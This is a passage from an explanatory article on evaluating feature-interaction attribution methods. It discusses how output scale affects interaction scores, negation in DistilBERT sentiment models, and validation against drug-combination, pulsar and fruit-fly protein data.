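The adjectives interact positively in the probability but not in the logit. The first adjective lowers the probability by 0.38, so the second can lower it only a little further.

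This explanation is not sufficient for DistilBERT. Its confidence rises from 0.9981 with one adjective to 0.9984 with four, which is a change from 6.26 to 6.44 on the logit scale. If the adjectives had additive effects on the logit, adding three strongly negative words should have changed it much more. The network's response therefore seems to level off before the conversion to a probability. Tsang and colleagues, who explain logits, also found a positive Shapley-Taylor score for "bad" and "awful" in BERT.

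The same issue arises with other scales. Suppose a driver's claim rate is 0.1 per year, being young doubles it, and a powerful car triples it. A young driver with a powerful car then has a rate of 0.6. The second difference is 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.2, but on a logarithmic scale it is zero. Gao and Sun analyse insurance claims on the logarithmic scale because insurers typically set prices by multiplying such factors. Someone who wants the expected number of claims may prefer the original scale.

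Some interactions exist on every scale. If a feature raises the output in one context and lowers it in another, no increasing transformation of the output can make its effect additive. For example, "not" should make "bad" more positive and "good" more negative.

### What the film reviews show

DistilBERT has a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", which fits this pattern, and the smaller network does not. DistilBERT was also more accurate on the validation reviews, at 91% against 82%. But the comparison of pair scores uses only one sentence. The smaller network's strongest scores were around 0.0015, compared with around 0.4 for DistilBERT, so its negative scores may mean very little. The smaller network also ends in a sigmoid, which can shrink the scores.

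Users can test negation directly by comparing the network's outputs for "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad". If adding "not" lowers the output for "good" and raises it for "bad", the network has learned an interaction that does not depend on the output's scale. Repeating this with many adjectives would give stronger evidence than a single matrix of interaction scores.

Examples that make sense to a reader are also easy to select. Janizek and colleagues show several that don't make sense. In one review, "a" and "good" interact negatively, and in another, "this" and "english" interact positively. They suggest that the model may have learned odd patterns, the data may be biased, or interactions among more than two words may be involved. Any of these is possible, but if we can always blame a surprising score on the model or the data, such examples can't show whether the method is right.

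### Drug combinations and other outside data

The most convincing application uses measurements that the model was not given. Janizek and colleagues trained their leukaemia model on 12,362 samples, each combining one patient's cells with two drugs. The part of the network they explained had 1,235 inputs, which described the drugs, their molecular targets and the activity of groups of genes. The negative interaction between venetoclax and artemisinin varied between patients.

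To check it, they used separate data on the response to each drug alone. For drugs a and b, they calculated the combination index:

CI = Cₐ/Sₐ + C_b/S_b

S is the dose of a drug that kills half of the cells alone, and C is its dose in a combination that also kills half of them. A value below 1 means that the drugs reinforce each other, and a value above 1 means that they work against each other. Janizek and colleagues split the samples with this drug pair into these two groups, and the IH scores were higher in the group where the drugs reinforced each other (p = 2.31 × 10⁻⁴).

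This is better evidence than a plausible example, but it has weaknesses:

- The network learned to predict the response to the combination, which also determines the numerators in the index. A score that merely followed the predicted response might separate the groups too. Comparing IH with the prediction itself would show how much the interaction score adds.
- Janizek and colleagues used all samples with this drug pair, and 80% of the full data set had served as training data.
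- They report the test for only one of the 1,035 possible pairs of the 46 drugs.
- The index and IH define the absence of interaction differently. A drug combined with itself always has an index of 1, because half of the usual dose comes from each part. IH can still report an interaction in this case if the response to the dose is nonlinear.

The result therefore supports the claim that IH can distinguish patients in whom the two drugs work well together from those in whom they do not. It does not test whether the size of the scores is correct.

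When no outside measurements exist, a plot of the original data can sometimes confirm an interaction. Janizek and colleagues trained a network to distinguish pulsars, a type of rotating star, from radio interference. One feature described how peaked the signal was. When this feature was between 0 and 2, a second feature, the variability of another measurement, helped separate the two classes. The interaction scores from Expected Hessians were highest in the same range. This shows that the network had learned a real pattern in its data and the method detected it.

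Chen and colleagues compared their results with known interactions between proteins that control genes in fruit fly embryos. The data had 36 features, so there were 630 possible pairs. When they used Expected Hessians and their correction, three of the top five pairs from a standard neural network and all five from a transformer were on a list of well-established interactions.

The list is incomplete, so a missing pair may still be real. Chen and colleagues explain some of the missing pairs through indirect links, in which both proteins interact with the same third protein. Such links are weak support, because many protein pairs in a large database share a partner.
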